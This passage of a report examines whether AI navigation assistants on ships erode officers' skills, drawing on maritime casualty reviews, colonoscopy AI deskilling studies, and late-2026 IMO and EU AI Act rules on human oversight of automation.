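In their comments, participants valued the assistant as an extra tool for understanding traffic and a source of confidence for young officers. They worried about failed sensors, GPS interference, extra alarms, and encounters in which one manoeuvre creates the next problem. One feared that "the OOW [officer of the watch] would stop thinking by himself", and another wrote that junior officers would "no longer learn to judge traffic situations".

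The fear that officers will stop thinking during a watch calls for a different remedy from the fear that juniors will never learn to judge traffic. An officer who already has the skill might use it if something prompted a check. Drills in which an instructor contradicts the AI would help a junior who lacks that skill only alongside practice without the AI.

### Whether technology moves risk or removes it

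The Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners, runs a project called STEER with Lloyd's Register Foundation to study how technology affects seafarers. The project's first report, *The evidence, the gaps and the way forward*, appeared in autumn 2026 and draws on academic and industry research, casualty investigations and conversations with seafarers. According to the institute's announcement in The Maritime Executive, *Seafarer Experience Must Shape Maritime Technology*, the evidence suggests that technology often shifts risk instead of eliminating it.

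The project reviewed 471 casualties from 2005 to 2025. In 43 per cent, at least one human-factor cause involved equipment or working conditions. Technology was the direct cause in 35 cases, or about 7 per cent. Safety-management failures were present in 31 of those 35 and inadequate resourcing in 27, so companies bear much of the responsibility. But the announcement gives no matching figures for the other 436 cases, so it is unclear whether either problem is more common when technology is the direct cause.

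ECDIS removed the delay in plotting positions by hand, but it introduced safety settings that crews misunderstand and alarms that they silence. Casualty records can reveal the new kinds of accident that result, but not how many of the old kind no longer happen. If a device prevents twenty groundings and causes five, only the five appear in the records. A technology can therefore greatly reduce overall risk even though it introduces new risks.

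The review also found that crews misused, misunderstood or ignored technology more often than it broke down. Ignoring a working device is the opposite of automation bias, so these accidents cannot all count as over-reliance. The seafarers complained about excessive alarms, inconsistent interfaces and too little time to learn a new system, but did not object to technology as such.

The Nautical Institute's *STEER Project* (2026), an interview with two of the project's leaders, describes seafarers as cautious about live cameras and recordings on the bridge. This complicates Seaspan's approach, which depends on recording. Captains may learn from the recordings if they expect help from them, but if they expect to have to justify every departure from the assistant's advice, they may find it safer to follow that advice.

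### Losing a skill, or just using it less

The claim that seafarers lose skills rests largely on interviews, such as those in the ECDIS study, and on fears like those of the Antwerp participants. Neither project tested the same officers before and after years of using a tool. Medical researchers have come closer to such a test with doctors who look for growths during colonoscopies.

In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a Polish study of examinations done without AI, before and after clinics introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of these examinations before the introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network gives the likely range of the fall as 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The fall remained when the researchers allowed for factors such as patients'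 age and sex.

This was an observational study, so something else may have changed at the same time. The patients examined without AI may have differed in other ways, or the doctors may have been busier. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautions against concluding that AI alone caused the fall. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) likewise treats such results as a signal to investigate, not an established effect.

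A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who used AI in colonoscopy (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). Each of the 13 doctors worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again, over 5,013 examinations in total. The table shows how often they found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

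| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards than at the start. Of the 13 doctors, six found fewer growths afterwards, five found more and two found about the same number, about as expected from chance.

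The trial could still have missed a loss. The inexperienced doctors gained well over a year of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden it, and three of them did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two. The gap between their result and the Polish one could be due to chance, which would produce a difference that large about one time in 14. The two studies also counted different things.

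Pedersen and colleagues suggest another way to reconcile the Polish and Norwegian results. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their performance without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The fall in the Polish doctors' performance may therefore have been temporary. An earlier experiment found that doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when they had AI, and that habit could carry over to examinations without it. If so, the Polish doctors had kept their skill but begun to search less, which is closer to complacency.

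On a ship, a lapsed habit might return after a few watches without the assistant, while a lost skill needs retraining. To tell them apart, a company could test officers in a simulator without the assistant before installing it, every year afterwards, and again after several weeks without it. It would also need to test officers on ships that don't have the assistant, because skills change with age and practice too. The Norwegian experiment lasted a few years at most, much less than a career at sea, which can last forty years.

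### The rules in late 2026

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping regulator, adopted a safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The code is voluntary, applies to cargo ships and took effect on 1 July, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). The master keeps overall responsibility, even when not on board. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in 2032. Several delegations thought that unrealistic and suggested 2036.

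The MASS Code covers ships that people operate remotely or that can control their own actions without human intervention. A high degree of automation does not by itself bring a ship under the code, according to the NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, an analysis based on a late draft. An ordinary ship fitted with an assistant that only warns or recommends would therefore remain outside the code. Its officers must still follow the usual watchkeeping rules, including COLREG Rule 5 on keeping a lookout.

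Even for autonomous ships, IMO has postponed addressing human-automation interaction. Its code for these ships has provisions on the human element, and Saudi Arabia proposed adding human-automation interaction. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* records that the committee preferred to consider this during a later "experience-building phase". The committee ran out of time to plan that phase and left the work to its December 2026 session. If the plan requires operators to report both accidents and wrong advice that crews caught, it could produce the missing data.

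The same meeting approved a successor to AIS, which ships may use in place of AIS from 2028 if the new regulations come into force as expected. The new system lets a receiver check who sent a message, which makes it harder to fake a ship. But a ship with a spoofed GPS receiver would still broadcast a wrong position, so an assistant would still need radar or a camera to catch the error.

IMO is also revising the STCW Convention, which sets the minimum training for seafarers. It finished looking for gaps in the convention in February 2025, after examining 22 areas that included new technology, according to its *Sub-Committee on Human Element, Training and Watchkeeping, 11th session (HTW 11)* (2025). It began drafting amendments a year later. Nautilus Federation's *Tales from the international training review* gives 2029 or 2030 as the expected end date.

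The Nautical Institute's *IMO STCW Review* (2026) describes a provisional plan to let simulator training replace up to three months of the sea time that officers need for their first certificate, which could affect how they learn to judge traffic. Trainees would see less real traffic, but instructors could show them equipment failures they might not meet in years at sea. Whether this is a good exchange depends on whether the courses include such failures.

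Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act names automation bias and requires makers of high-risk AI systems to enable human overseers to remain aware that they may tend to over-rely on the output. Awareness may not be enough to prevent this, since Skitka's students followed wrong directives even after an explanation of the errors.

Article 14 does not apply directly to marine equipment, which the Act leaves under the EU's Marine Equipment Directive. The Act requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it sets technical standards under that directive. An ECDIS with built-in AI would have to meet those requirements only if a future marine standard included them. The directive mainly covers equipment that international conventions require ships to carry, so an optional camera assistant may fall outside it. Such an assistant would probably not count as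 high-risk under the Act's separate list of high-risk uses either, because that list includes managing road traffic but not navigating ships.
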